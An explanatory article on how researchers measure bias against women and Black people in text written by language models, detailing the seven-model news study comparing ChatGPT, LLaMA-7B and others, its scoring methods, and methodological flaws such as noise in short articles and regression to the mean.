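# Discrimination Against Women and Black People in Text Written by Language Models, and How ChatGPT, LLaMA and Other Models Compare

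## What counts as discrimination in text that a language model writes?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It writes by repeating that prediction, and people now use it for news copy, stories, reference letters and advice. Since 2019 researchers have audited this text for how it treats women and Black people, examining who appears in it, in which roles, and how they are described. Most audits have found some disadvantage for both groups. The size of the disadvantage depends on the model and the task, and at least as much on what the auditor compares the text with. Some recent models favour women on some tasks.

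### How a language model writes

A user types a prompt, and the model calculates how likely each possible next word is. The software picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this same cycle in chatbots such as ChatGPT. The choice of word is usually partly random. After "The nurse picked up", a model might continue with "her" in most runs and "his" in a few. A single story about a female nurse is therefore very weak evidence of discrimination, so auditors collect hundreds or thousands of answers to the same prompt.

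The likelihoods come from the model's first training, which developers call pre-training. The model predicts each next word in a very large body of text, and a procedure adjusts its parameters (the numbers that produce the predictions) to make the word that actually came next more likely. The result is a base model, which continues a text roughly as the training text would have continued. If the writers of that text mostly referred to a nurse as "she", a base model will tend to do so too. The procedure does not separate facts about nursing from the habits of people who write about nurses.

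Base models are hard to use and can produce harmful text, as CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* explains, so developers train most of them further. One method is to train the model to predict more text of a chosen kind. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards the model for answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a series of mathematics lessons, explains that workers flag unhelpful or problematic predictions and their corrections change the model's parameters again. Researchers disagree about whether this further training removes a bias or only hides it.

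ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot, which has run on many different models, while LLaMA, later spelled Llama, is a family of models from Meta in several sizes and generations. A claim such as "ChatGPT is less biased than LLaMA" is therefore only definite if it gives versions and dates. Even two of the earlier ChatGPT models differed greatly: GPT-3.5 could take in about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and GPT-4 about 32,000, according to TechTarget's *How do LLMs like ChatGPT work?* *Bias of AI-Generated Content* (Fang, Che and colleagues, 2023), the seven-model news study, compared ChatGPT with LLaMA-7B, the smallest of the first LLaMA models. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 and Llama 2, along with one model each from Google and Anthropic, in the second half of 2023.

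### Bias, and three forms of it

Fang and colleagues take their definition of bias from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 reserved the word for computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups" in favour of others. Both conditions must be met. One insulting paragraph among ten thousand harmless ones is unfair but not systematic. A model that always gives male names to the members of a men's football team does so systematically, but it treats nobody unfairly. Researchers can check whether a pattern is systematic by counting, but to decide whether it is unfair they must judge what fair text would look like, and most of the disputes in this field start with that judgement.

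"Discrimination" also has a wider meaning here than in employment law, because text can be discriminatory even if nobody has lost a job. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) separates representational harms, which spread a demeaning or narrow picture of a group, from allocational harms, which reduce a person's chances of getting something like a job. Stories and news reports mostly cause representational harms, but a reference letter can cause both kinds.

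Shieh and colleagues divide representational harm into omission, subordination and stereotyping. Omission means that a group appears less often than the baseline would predict, as when a model writes a thousand stories about American doctors and six of the doctors are Black. Subordination means that a group appears more often in the weaker role than in the stronger one, as when Black characters are the struggling student far more often than the star student who helps. Stereotyping means that a model gives members of a group the traits or occupations conventionally associated with it, as when it repeatedly makes women nurses, maids and waitresses.

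Omission and subordination can change in opposite directions, and a single "bias score" can hide this. For example, a developer who doubles the number of Black characters in a model's stories reduces omission but worsens subordination if all the new characters are struggling students.

It also matters how race or sex gets into the text. A prompt that begins "The Black woman works as a" states the identity outright, and most early audits used prompts of this type. Implied identity comes through a name, a pronoun or a dialect. Shieh and colleagues asked for stories about people whom the prompt described only as American, and then looked at whom the models had invented. In 90.9% of the answers the characters had first names and nothing more, so race had to come from the name. For each name the researchers took the share of its bearers who belonged to each race, largely from Florida voter records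 covering 27.4 million people:

P(race | name) = P(name and race) / P(name)

If 60% of the voters with a certain name had registered as Black, a character with that name would count as 0.6 of a Black character. The method gives sensible totals over thousands of stories but reveals little about any one character's race, since someone named Joy may be of any race. Its advantage is realism, because people who ask a chatbot for a story or a letter seldom mention anyone's race.

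### Compared with what?

Every finding of bias depends on the baseline that the auditor compares the model's text with. Auditors use five baselines, and the same output can be biased by one and unbiased by another.

The simplest standard is equal shares, which means that half the characters should be women, or that each racial group should appear equally often. It needs no data. Fang and colleagues object that it ignores what a text is about. For example, a report on Argentina's victory in the 2022 men's World Cup will contain more male words than female ones because the players were men.

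One standard for judging a model's text is how closely it matches population or labour statistics. Kirk and colleagues compared the occupations a model generated with US government figures for 2019, partly because so much of the model's training text came from American sources. They note that these figures cover only one country and leave out informal work. A more serious problem is that job statistics reflect past discrimination, so a model that matches them exactly reproduces it.

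Comparing a model's text with human-written text on the same subject deals with the World Cup problem, since a human report of the match also mentions mostly men. But human writers are biased too. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that completely unbiased text may not exist, and use articles from the *New York Times* and Reuters as a substitute. They also cite earlier research showing that reporters tend to mention a man's contribution before a woman's equal contribution. A model can get a perfect score against this baseline by copying that habit.

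A researcher can also set the baseline by asking people the same question. If a survey asked a thousand adults to invent a character who is a nurse and 800 of them invented a woman, the baseline would be 80% women. This method suits judgements for which no official statistic exists, such as how competent a character sounds, but it treats the respondents' prejudices as the norm.

The remaining baseline is the model's own answer to a slightly different prompt. In a swap test, the experimenter changes only the name, sex or race and compares the results, so the subject matter cannot explain the gap. But because the experimenter specifies the person, the test cannot detect whether the model leaves some groups out. Not every difference is unfair, either. Kirk and colleagues found that the model they tested gave 4% of "Buddhist men" the job of monk, far above any plausible American figure, and they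 point out that writers often have a reason for mentioning that someone is Buddhist. The label changes what is likely to come next, even without prejudice.

A small example shows how much hangs on the choice. Suppose a model writes a thousand stories about American nurses and makes 750 of the nurses women. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts women at 87.3% of registered nurses in 2025. (The figure averages eleven months, because a government shutdown cost the survey its October, according to USAFacts' *How many nurses are there in the US?*, which also gives women's share of the whole workforce as 47%.)

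| Baseline | Women's share | A model at 75% has |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 25 points too many women |
| All US workers, 2025 | 47% | 28 points too many women |
| US registered nurses, 2025 | 87.3% | 12.3 points too few women |

An auditor who uses equal shares as the baseline will report that the model stereotypes women as nurses, while one who uses the nursing figures will report that it leaves women out of a profession they dominate. Both have counted correctly, so a percentage can't establish bias without a stated baseline. A swap test can't settle the disagreement, because the nurse's sex is in the output and not in the prompt. The nursing figures seem the right standard for text meant to describe American hospitals as they are, and equal shares are easier to defend for, say, a careers leaflet for schools.

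### The first measurements, 2019 to 2021

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), Sheng, Chang and colleagues ran an early swap test on GPT-2, a base model from OpenAI. They wrote ten sentence openings, five about work ("worked as") and five about reputation ("was known for"), and varied whether the person was a man or woman, Black or White, or gay or straight. In one completion the Black man had been a pimp for 15 years; in another the White man was a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor and president of the United States. Standard software for scoring the tone of a text rated the pimp sentence neutral, so the researchers devised a measure called regard, which is how well or badly a sentence leads readers to think of the group in it. Annotators rated sentences with the group's name blanked out, and the researchers trained a classifier on 212 of those ratings to score 500 completions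 for each group and type of opening. Completions about Black people scored worse than those about White people for both types of opening. Completions about women scored worse than those about men when the opening was about work, but men got more negative completions when it was about reputation. The classifier was right a little under 80% of the time on a test set of only 30 sentences, so the direction of these gaps is more reliable than their size.

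Kirk and colleagues studied occupations in 396,000 completions from the smallest GPT-2. Eight jobs covered half of the answers for "the woman", compared with sixteen for "the man". GPT-2 described 11% of women as nurses, while about 4% of working American women were nurses. The top five jobs made up 41% of the answers for women, compared with 17% in the labour statistics. For Black women, the top five were waitress, nurse, maid, prostitute and teacher. But GPT-2 looked less segregated than the US workforce when the researchers measured the share of each job that went to women. After they rescaled its answers to the make-up of that workforce, women's share was about 9 percentage points higher than in the US data for jobs dominated by men, and 6.5 points lower for jobs dominated by women. These results are compatible because the share of women who are nurses differs from the share of nurses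 who are women, and a model can be too high on one and too low on the other. Kirk and colleagues left open whether a model ought to reflect existing inequality or correct for it.

*Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) used human writing as the baseline for stories. Lucy and Bamman took sentences about 2,154 main characters from 402 novels, none containing "he" or "she", had GPT-3 (GPT-2's much larger successor) continue each one, and compared the results with the novelists' own text. Men outnumbered women in both. GPT-3 tied its female characters to family, feelings and the body, and its male characters to politics, war, sport and crime, much as the novels did (the two sets of differences correlated at 0.84). By that baseline, GPT-3 was about as stereotyped as published fiction. But GPT-3 sometimes made the same character a woman in one run and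 a man in the next, so Lucy and Bamman could also compare 7,334 pairs of stories that began with identical sentences. In these pairs, the women's looks were still described more, and the women still had less power. Female characters generally scored highest on intellect, though the gap was not statistically significant in the paired stories. Using forceful verbs in the opening sentence did not help much, since the women in those stories were still less powerful on average than male characters in general.

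## What did the seven-model news study find?

In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in March 2024, Fang and colleagues had seven language models write news articles, then compared each article with the one that the *New York Times* or Reuters had published under the same headline. Black people made up a smaller share of racial mentions in every model's articles than in the originals, and White people made up a larger share. ChatGPT usually stayed closest to the originals, and LLaMA-7B did worse than ChatGPT on almost every measure. The evidence about women is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, and all seven models are now old.

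### The articles and the models

The sample has 8,629 articles, of which 4,860 are from the *New York Times* (3 December 2022 to 22 April 2023) and 3,769 are from Reuters (2 to 22 April 2023). Fang and colleagues wanted recent articles so that the models would not have seen them in training. The *Times* articles cover seven subjects, with about 900 each on arts, health, politics and sport. The Reuters articles are less varied, and 2,145 of them are business and finance stories. About a quarter of the whole sample is therefore business news from three weeks in April.

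The choice of outlets matters because their articles are the baseline. To support their choice, the researchers cite the *Times*'s top score from NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, and a 1995 paper by Hannabuss that describes Reuters as accurate and unbiased. Even so, the outlets' articles contained far fewer female words than male words on average.

Each prompt gave the model a headline, such as "Argentina Wins the 2022 World Cup, Defeating France", and told it to write a news article with that title. Journalists had already chosen the topics, so the study compares only how the stories are written. If a newspaper runs few stories about women, the models' articles will reflect that, but it does not count against them. The comparison is not quite equal, because the journalist had notes and interviews, while the model had about ten words and had to fill in the rest.

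| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Human-feedback training | Average article (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | Zellers and colleagues | 2019 | 1.5 billion | No | 575 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 774 million | No | 373 |
| GPT-3-curie | OpenAI | 2020 | 13 billion | No | 209 |
| GPT-3-davinci | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | No | 254 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 2022 | 175 billion | Yes | 292 |
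| Cohere | Cohere | 2022 | 52.4 billion | Not disclosed | 505 |
| LLaMA-7B | Meta | 2023 | 7 billion | No | 208 |

Grover, built by Zellers and colleagues, is the only one of the seven models designed specifically to write news. Its prompt was the headline alone. The original articles averaged 675 words, more than three times the average for LLaMA-7B's articles.

Curie is probably about half the size that the table gives. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the GPT-3 models it sold, so EleutherAI, a research group, ran them on standard tests and compared the scores with those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Davinci's scores matched those of the version with 175 billion parameters. Curie's were closer to those of the version with 6.7 billion than to those of the one with 13 billion.

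The name "ChatGPT" is vague too. Fang and colleagues date the model to November 2022 but used it through OpenAI's programming interface, or API, which lets developers send prompts automatically. OpenAI introduced a "ChatGPT API" in March 2023 and later explained in *GPT-4 API general availability* that the name meant GPT-3.5 Turbo. The study therefore probably used an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

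Nobody outside OpenAI can now run the same test on its GPT-3 models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down curie and davinci on 4 January 2024, two months before the study appeared in the journal. It withdrew the original GPT-3.5 Turbo that September and set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the last version of that model. By contrast, the researchers could download Grover, GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B and run them on their own machines. Newer models may be biased in a different direction. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) reports that four models, including GPT-4, under-represented both White and Black people when they invented American workers, and that three of the four over-represented women.

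### Turning an article into a number

Fang and colleagues measured bias at the word, sentence and document levels. The word level is the simplest, and most of the figures people quote from the study come from it.

The researchers counted female and male words using two lists of 20 words each. The female list has pronouns such as "she" and "her", general words such as "woman" and "girls", and family words such as "mother" and "niece". The male list has their counterparts. The lists leave out names, titles and job words, as well as "wife" and "husband". A report that names a female minister ten times but never uses "she" or "her" may be counted as having no female words.

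To measure race, the researchers counted "White", "Black" and "Asian" when the next word was an occupation or came from the gender lists, so "black teacher" counted and "black ball" did not. They also counted named people. Google software found the names in the original and generated articles and linked them to Wikipedia pages, which the researchers used to code each person as White, Black or Asian. They coded 27,453 names this way, and each mention of "Donald Trump" counted as a White word. People invented by a model have no Wikipedia page, so a fictional Black teacher would count only if the article used a phrase like "Black teacher".

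The next step converts the counts into shares:

female share = female words / (female words + male words)

The bias score of an article is the distance between its shares and those of the original. The researchers used the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest amount of "earth" that would have to move to turn one set of piles into another. Here the piles are the groups' shares, and moving one unit of share from any group to any other costs 1. With two groups, the shares add up to 1. If the female share is too low by some amount, the male share is too high by exactly that amount, and one move corrects both. The distance is then just the absolute difference:

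W = |female share in the model's article − female share in the original|

The male shares give the same answer. Suppose that an original and a model's version of it contain these words:

| | Female words | Male words | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Model's article | 3 | 12 | 20% |

The distance is |0.20 − 0.40| = 0.20. The lengths of the articles drop out, because only the shares enter the formula.

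With three racial groups, the distance is the size of the largest difference in share. Suppose an original has 60% White, 30% Black and 10% Asian words, and the model's version has 80%, 20% and 0%. The White share is 20 points too high, and the Black and Asian shares are each 10 points too low. Moving 20 points from White to the other two groups corrects all three shares, so the distance is 0.20. The three differences always add up to zero, so the largest balances the other two.

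A model's overall score is the average distance over all its articles. The score doesn't show which way the text shifted. If the model in the example had written 9 female and 6 male words, the female share would have risen to 60% and the distance would still have been 0.20. A model could also score 0.20 without changing women's average share, by moving half its articles 20 points towards women and the other half 20 points towards men. Fang and colleagues therefore also report how many articles had a smaller female or Black share than the original, counting even a fall from 40% to 39%, and how large the average drop was in those articles.

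### Results for words

The table gives the average distances, with the number of article pairs behind each one.

| Model | Gender score | Pairs | Race score | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.1536 | 3,594 | 0.2331 | 3,738 |
| GPT-3-davinci | 0.1686 | 3,807 | 0.2439 | 3,854 |
| GPT-3-curie | 0.1860 | 3,316 | 0.2655 | 3,848 |
| Cohere | 0.1965 | 5,067 | 0.2668 | 4,793 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.2304 | 2,818 | 0.2913 | 2,764 |
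| Grover | 0.2407 | 5,671 | 0.3740 | 5,410 |
| GPT-2 | 0.3201 | 5,150 | 0.4025 | 4,203 |

ChatGPT's gender score means that the female share of its gendered words differed from the original's by an average of 15.36 percentage points. For LLaMA-7B, the average difference was 23.04 points. The models rank in the same order for race as for gender.

ChatGPT's lead over LLaMA-7B is too large to be chance. On gender, the 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance variation between articles, run from 0.1455 to 0.1617 for ChatGPT and from 0.2195 to 0.2412 for LLaMA-7B. ChatGPT's lead over GPT-3-davinci is much less certain. Their intervals on race overlap considerably (0.2236 to 0.2426 for ChatGPT and 0.2344 to 0.2534 for GPT-3-davinci), so their order could easily be chance.

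The pair counts are well below 8,629 because the researchers had to drop a pair if either article contained no words they could count, which happened more often with short articles. ChatGPT's gender score covers 42% of the headlines, LLaMA-7B's 33% and Grover's 66%, so the scores come from partly different sets of stories.

The next table shows how often female or Black words were less frequent in the models' versions than in the originals. It includes only originals that contained at least one such word, since the frequency could not fall in the others.

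| Model | Articles with a smaller female share | Average drop (points) | Articles with a smaller Black share | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.63% | 24.50 | 62.10% | 30.39 |
| GPT-3-davinci | 56.12% | 27.36 | 60.94% | 31.94 |
| GPT-3-curie | 56.04% | 26.39 | 65.61% | 35.89 |
| Cohere | 59.36% | 29.68 | 65.50% | 33.58 |
| LLaMA-7B | 62.26% | 32.61 | 65.16% | 37.18 |
| Grover | 73.89% | 39.64 | 81.30% | 48.64 |
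| GPT-2 | 69.24% | 43.38 | 71.94% | 45.28 |

ChatGPT had the smallest average drop in the female share, but both GPT-3 models had slightly fewer articles in which that share fell. This contradicts Fang and colleagues' claim that ChatGPT discriminated least against women on both measures. GPT-3-davinci also had fewer articles with a smaller Black share. These gaps are only about half a point to a point, so the three models are roughly level on how often the female share fell. The average drops cover only the articles in which the share fell, not everything a model wrote. ChatGPT's drop of 24.50 points, for example, is an average over 1,158 articles and excludes those in which the female share rose.

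For race, the researchers also averaged the signed changes, so increases and decreases could cancel out. The table shows the change in percentage points from the original article to the model's.

| Model | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | +20.07 | −11.74 | −8.34 |
| GPT-2 | +3.62 | −1.97 | −1.65 |
| GPT-3-curie | +4.67 | −4.13 | −0.55 |
| GPT-3-davinci | +2.47 | −2.27 | −0.20 |
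| ChatGPT | +2.35 | −1.93 | −0.42 |
| Cohere | +2.60 | −2.68 | +0.08 |
| LLaMA-7B | +2.65 | −2.80 | +0.15 |

The White share rose and the Black share fell in all seven models, and all of these changes were statistically significant. The Asian share fell significantly only in Grover and GPT-2. The fall in the Black share is the study's best evidence that the models omit Black people, because it remains even when articles in which that share rose are included.

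The average fall in Black share was also much smaller than the distances suggest. ChatGPT's race score was 23 points, but its Black share fell by about 2 points on average, because most of the distance came from changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. GPT-2 had the worst race score of the seven models, but its Black share fell by almost exactly as much as ChatGPT's. GPT-2's score was worse because its articles resembled the originals less. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT did better than LLaMA-7B on average change in Black share, since their intervals overlap (−2.98 to −0.88 for ChatGPT and −4.19 to −1.41 for LLaMA-7B).

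Fang and colleagues don't report the net change in women's share of words, but their published numbers imply it. ChatGPT's 3,594 gender distances averaged 0.1536, for a total of about 552. The 1,158 articles in which the female share fell had an average drop of 0.2450, or about 284 in total, so the remaining 268 must be gains. The net loss of about 16 over 3,594 articles averages 0.4 of a percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The same arithmetic gives a loss of 7.3 points for Grover, 1.0 for GPT-2, 0.7 for GPT-3-davinci and 0.4 for both Cohere and LLaMA-7B, and a gain of 1.2 for GPT-3-curie. So at the word level, only Grover reduced women's average share by much. The other models often wrote fewer female words than the journalists when a story had a woman in it, but they made up for most of this in other articles.

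### Tone

A model could mention women as often as a newspaper does and still write about them more harshly. To check for this, Fang and colleagues assigned each sentence to the group whose words appeared in it most often, and discarded ties. The method is crude. One of their examples mentions a novelist's "harsh treatment of some of the women in his life" but counts as a sentence about men because it has three male words and one female word.

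A program called TextBlob then rated the sentiment of each sentence from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Another, Detoxify, rated toxicity, meaning rudeness, disrespect and profanity, from 0 to 1. For each pair of articles, the researchers compared the model's average rating for each group with the journalist's and kept the largest difference. If a model's sentences about women averaged 0.05 and the journalist's 0.15, while their sentences about men averaged 0.12 and 0.10, the differences would be 0.10 and 0.02, and the pair would score 0.10. Like the word score, this score doesn't show whether the model wrote more or less favorably about a group than the journalist did, so a model that wrote more favorably about women would also score badly.

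The models' gender scores for sentiment were close together, from 0.1396 for Cohere to 0.1701 for GPT-2. In 80% of the original articles, the average sentiment rating for women was between −0.05 and 0.26, so the typical gap between a model's article and the journalist's was nearly half the width of that range.

For six of the seven models, fewer than half of the generated articles were more negative about women than the originals. The share was lowest for ChatGPT, at 39.50%, and was 48.85% for LLaMA-7B. Only GPT-2 exceeded half, at 51.33%. For Black people the share was below half in all seven models, and ChatGPT's was again the lowest, at 39.22%. Fang and colleagues emphasise how far sentiment fell in the articles that were more negative. For women, the average drop in those articles was 0.1321 for ChatGPT and 0.1488 for LLaMA-7B. These drops are sizeable, but the average change was bound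 to be negative because it covers only the articles that were more negative than the originals.

The models' ranking depends heavily on the measure. Cohere's sentiment about racial groups was the closest to that of the original articles, with a score of 0.1348, but it also had the highest proportion of articles that were more negative about Black people than the originals, 48.85%.

The models differed more clearly in toxicity, although little of the text was toxic. In the original articles, 80% of the toxicity ratings for women lay between 0 and 0.02. GPT-2's articles were more toxic than the originals towards women in 59.52% of cases and towards Black people in 56.50%. The figures were 36.03% and 34.61% for LLaMA-7B, and 29.10% and 32.91% for ChatGPT. In the articles that were more toxic towards women, the toxicity of sentences about women rose by an average of 0.0946 for GPT-2 and 0.0225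 for ChatGPT.

### Topics

At the document level, the researchers examined what the articles were about using a topic model. This statistical method finds topics, which are sets of words that tend to occur together, and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They trained versions with 200, 250 and 300 topics on all the articles, both human-written and generated, and kept the one with 250 because it best predicted unseen articles.

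The topics had no sex or race at first, so the researchers had to attach them to groups. They gave each sentence its single most likely topic and counted how many sentences on that topic were about women, about men or about neither. Then they compared each count with the number that chance would produce:

expected count = (sentences on the topic × sentences about the group) / all sentences

A topic belonged to a group if the real count of sentences about that group was more than three standard deviations above the expected count. In ChatGPT's articles, one topic had 559 sentences about women, 80 about men and 473 about neither, so it became a female topic. Its most typical words include "artist", "gallery", "husband" and "daughter". Those of a male topic include "trump", "desantis" and "election". Among the racial topics, one on Russia and Ukraine counted as White, one on racism and diversity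 as Black, and one on China as Asian.

The study then calculated an article's female share by dividing the proportion of its text on female topics by the combined proportion on female and male topics. It measured the distance from the original with the same formula it used for words. The female share can change even if no one in the article is a woman, because it depends on topics. If a journalist's profile of a politician focuses on her paintings and a model's version focuses on the election, the model's version has a lower female share, even if both use "she" throughout.

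The table brings together the overall scores for tone and topics. A lower score means a smaller difference from the originals.

| Model | Sentiment: gender | Sentiment: race | Toxicity: gender | Toxicity: race | Topics: gender | Topics: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.1399 | 0.1493 | 0.0209 | 0.0186 | 0.2452 | 0.3163 |
| GPT-3-davinci | 0.1416 | 0.1842 | 0.0247 | 0.0270 | 0.2368 | 0.3042 |
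| GPT-3-curie | 0.1487 | 0.1494 | 0.0266 | 0.0216 | 0.2697 | 0.3126 |
| Cohere | 0.1396 | 0.1348 | 0.0257 | 0.0222 | 0.2385 | 0.2815 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.1549 | 0.1505 | 0.0280 | 0.0230 | 0.2516 | 0.3982 |
| Grover | 0.1483 | 0.1480 | 0.0351 | 0.0609 | 0.2377 | 0.4853 |
| GPT-2 | 0.1701 | 0.1888 | 0.0691 | 0.0761 | 0.2909 | 0.5448 |

ChatGPT ranked only fourth of the seven models on both topic scores, but it reduced the share of female and Black topics least often. The share of female topics was smaller than in the original in 25.86% of its articles, and the share of Black topics was smaller in 24.23%. For LLaMA-7B, the figures were 35.91% and 41.86%, and the second was the highest of the seven. These percentages are much lower than the ones for words, but the two sets aren't comparable, because the researchers counted all pairs of articles for topics but only pairs whose original had a share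 that could fall for words.

Fang and colleagues conclude that every model was biased against women at this level, but their figures don't support that for the newer models. If gains and losses are added up as they were for words, the share of female topics fell by about 5 points in Grover and 7 in GPT-2, but it rose in the other five models, by about 3 points in LLaMA-7B and 11 in ChatGPT. These net figures are rougher than the ones for words because the researchers assigned topics to groups separately for each model's articles, so a topic could be female in one set and neutral in another. Still, an average rise in female topics is hard to interpret as omission of women.

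### How the seven models rank

Each model has eight overall scores, one for gender and one for race on each of words, sentiment, toxicity and topics. ChatGPT did best on both word scores and both toxicity scores, Cohere on both sentiment scores and racial topics, and GPT-3-davinci on gender topics. GPT-2 was last on all eight.

Two of the four results where another model scored better than ChatGPT mean little. Cohere led by only 0.0003 on gender sentiment, and GPT-3-davinci led on gender topics, but its confidence interval overlaps with ChatGPT's. Cohere's leads on racial sentiment and racial topics are well outside the margin of error. The evidence that ChatGPT is the least biased model is therefore stronger for gender than for race, if bias means distance from the *Times* and Reuters.

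ChatGPT did better on the sixteen measures of loss, which cover how often women or Black people fared worse than in the original articles, and by how much, for words, sentiment, toxicity and topics. It was best on thirteen. The exceptions were the proportions of articles with fewer female words and with fewer Black words, and the size of the fall in sentiment about women, where GPT-3-curie did slightly better. In a separate experiment, ChatGPT was also the only model that refused any of the openly sexist prompts.

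ChatGPT beat LLaMA-7B on all eight overall scores and all sixteen measures of loss. This does not show that OpenAI's models were less biased than Meta's in general. LLaMA-7B was a base model from a family with versions of up to 65 billion parameters, while ChatGPT was a finished product trained with human feedback. Fang and colleagues partly attribute ChatGPT's lead to that training.

Size may explain some of the gap. Among OpenAI's models, the gender score for words fell from 0.3201 in GPT-2 to 0.1860 in GPT-3-curie and 0.1686 in GPT-3-davinci, so most of the improvement came well before the largest size. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest that users choose a model size that suits the task instead of simply the largest. But size can't explain everything. Curie was three years older than LLaMA-7B, also had no human-feedback training and, if EleutherAI is right about its size, was about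 as large, yet its articles stayed closer to the originals on both word scores.

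## How much of that gap is discrimination and how much is method?

Much of the gap in the study's main scores comes from the method. Random variation in short articles raises the distances, and the selection of articles can make women's share appear to fall when its average has not changed. Neither flaw can explain why Black people's share fell in all seven models. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their newspapers cover women less than men and that they relied on a single sentiment program. They do not list random variation, the selection of articles or the mismatch between LLaMA-7B and ChatGPT as limitations.

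### Noise in short articles

Because the distance has no direction, a random excess of female words in one article and a random shortage in another both raise the score instead of offsetting each other.

Suppose that half the gendered words in an original are female, and that a model chooses each of its own gendered words by tossing a fair coin. This model has no bias. But if its article contains only two gendered words, the female share must be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the distance from the original averages 0.25. More words bring the average down:

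| Gendered words in the model's article | Average distance for the unbiased model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.156 |
| 9 | 0.137 |
| 20 | 0.088 |

If about 3% of words are gendered (an assumption for illustration), an average LLaMA-7B article of 208 words has six gendered words, a ChatGPT article of 292 words has nine, and an original of 675 words has twenty. ChatGPT's actual gender score was 0.1536, not far above what the coin-tosser would get with nine words. The table gives only a rough idea of how large the noise could be, because the gendered words in a real article are not independent coin tosses. In a report on a men's team, the subject determines almost all of them, and a profile of a woman repeats "she" many times.

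The problem is well known in other measurements of fairness. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied scores that summarise how much a model's accuracy differs between groups. They showed that chance pushes many of these scores upwards, because the average size of a set of differences is at least as large as the size of their average:

E|D| ≥ |E(D)|

Here D is a measured difference and E is its long-run average. The researchers could calculate the excess exactly and subtract it for one measure, the variance between groups, but they found no such formula for absolute differences. They warn that a common way of calculating confidence intervals can produce a range around the inflated number that misses the true one. When they corrected for noise in a standard data set on American incomes, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

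Two reporters who cover the same event also use different shares of female words. The average distance between, say, *Times* and Associated Press reports on the same events would show how much of the distance is ordinary variation between writers. Fang and colleagues give no such figure, so it is hard to say whether 0.15 is large.

Length does not explain the order of the models, though. GPT-3-curie's articles averaged 209 words, one more than LLaMA-7B's, yet its gender score was 0.1860 and LLaMA-7B's was 0.2304. Grover wrote the longest articles of the seven and had the second-worst score.

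### A loss with no change in the average

The claim that most articles reduced women's share has a different flaw. Fang and colleagues counted only originals that contained at least one female word. This invites regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one, so women's share could fall even without discrimination. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that evaluators without a comparison group can easily mistake regression to the mean for the effect of a programme. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* explains that it can also arise when a study admits only patients whose symptoms exceed a threshold, because some of them join at a bad moment and would have improved anyway.

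Four invented articles show how the same thing happens with words. The model in this example writes 30% female words whatever the headline is.

| Original's female share | Model's female share | Change (points) | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 | No |
| 0% | 30% | +30 | No |
| 40% | 30% | −10 | Yes |
| 80% | 30% | −50 | Yes |

Women's average share is 30% in both the originals and the model's versions. But by the study's measure, the share fell in every counted article, by an average of 30 points. The model mistakenly writes about a women's team as if most of the players were men, though it makes the opposite mistake just as often, and the filter excludes those articles.

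In the real study, 1,549 of ChatGPT's 3,594 originals had no female words, so the filter removed 43% of the pairs. Across all pairs, the female share fell in only 32% of ChatGPT's articles, and in between 32% and 40% for all seven models. It did not rise in all the rest, since some pairs had no female words in either article. GPT-2 comes closest to the invented model. The female share fell in 69% of its counted articles, by an average of 43 points, but the study's counts imply a net loss of only about 1 point.

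The percentages of articles with fewer Black words have the same weakness. The average changes in racial shares avoid it because they include every pair in which both articles had racial words, even if the original mentioned no Black people. The invented model's average change would be zero, so the filter doesn't explain ChatGPT's fall of about 2 points.

The gap may still be partly due to the task. A journalist names the people involved in an event, while a model that has only a headline may fill the article with the most famous people connected with the subject. If those people are more often White than the ones journalists name, the Black share will fall. The model would still be leaving Black people out, but giving it the journalist's notes might remove much of the gap, which Fang and colleagues did not test.

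### A second test with *Times* headlines

A separate measurement is useful because the net change in women's share is so small for most of the seven models. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, collected 13,371 *New York Times* articles from October 2023 to January 2024. They gave six base models each article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph, then let them continue for up to 200 tokens. They measured the ratio of male to female pronouns, which can show a shift toward either men or women and does not leave out originals without women. The last column converts the ratio into a share.

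| Text | Male pronouns per female pronoun | Female share |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.71 | 36.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 1.64 | 37.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.74 | 36.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 1.86 | 35.0% |
| LLaMA 13B | 1.89 | 34.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 1.87 | 34.8% |
| LLaMA 65B | 1.88 | 34.7% |

Women's share fell by about 2 points in all four LLaMA models, barely changed in Mistral and rose by a point in Falcon. The researchers give no significance test for these ratios, and they caution that the models may simply write "he" more often for people in general. Still, the four LLaMA results are similar enough that a small male skew in the first LLaMA family looks likely. A larger LLaMA did no better than a small one, which suggests that increasing a model's size doesn't generally fix the problem.

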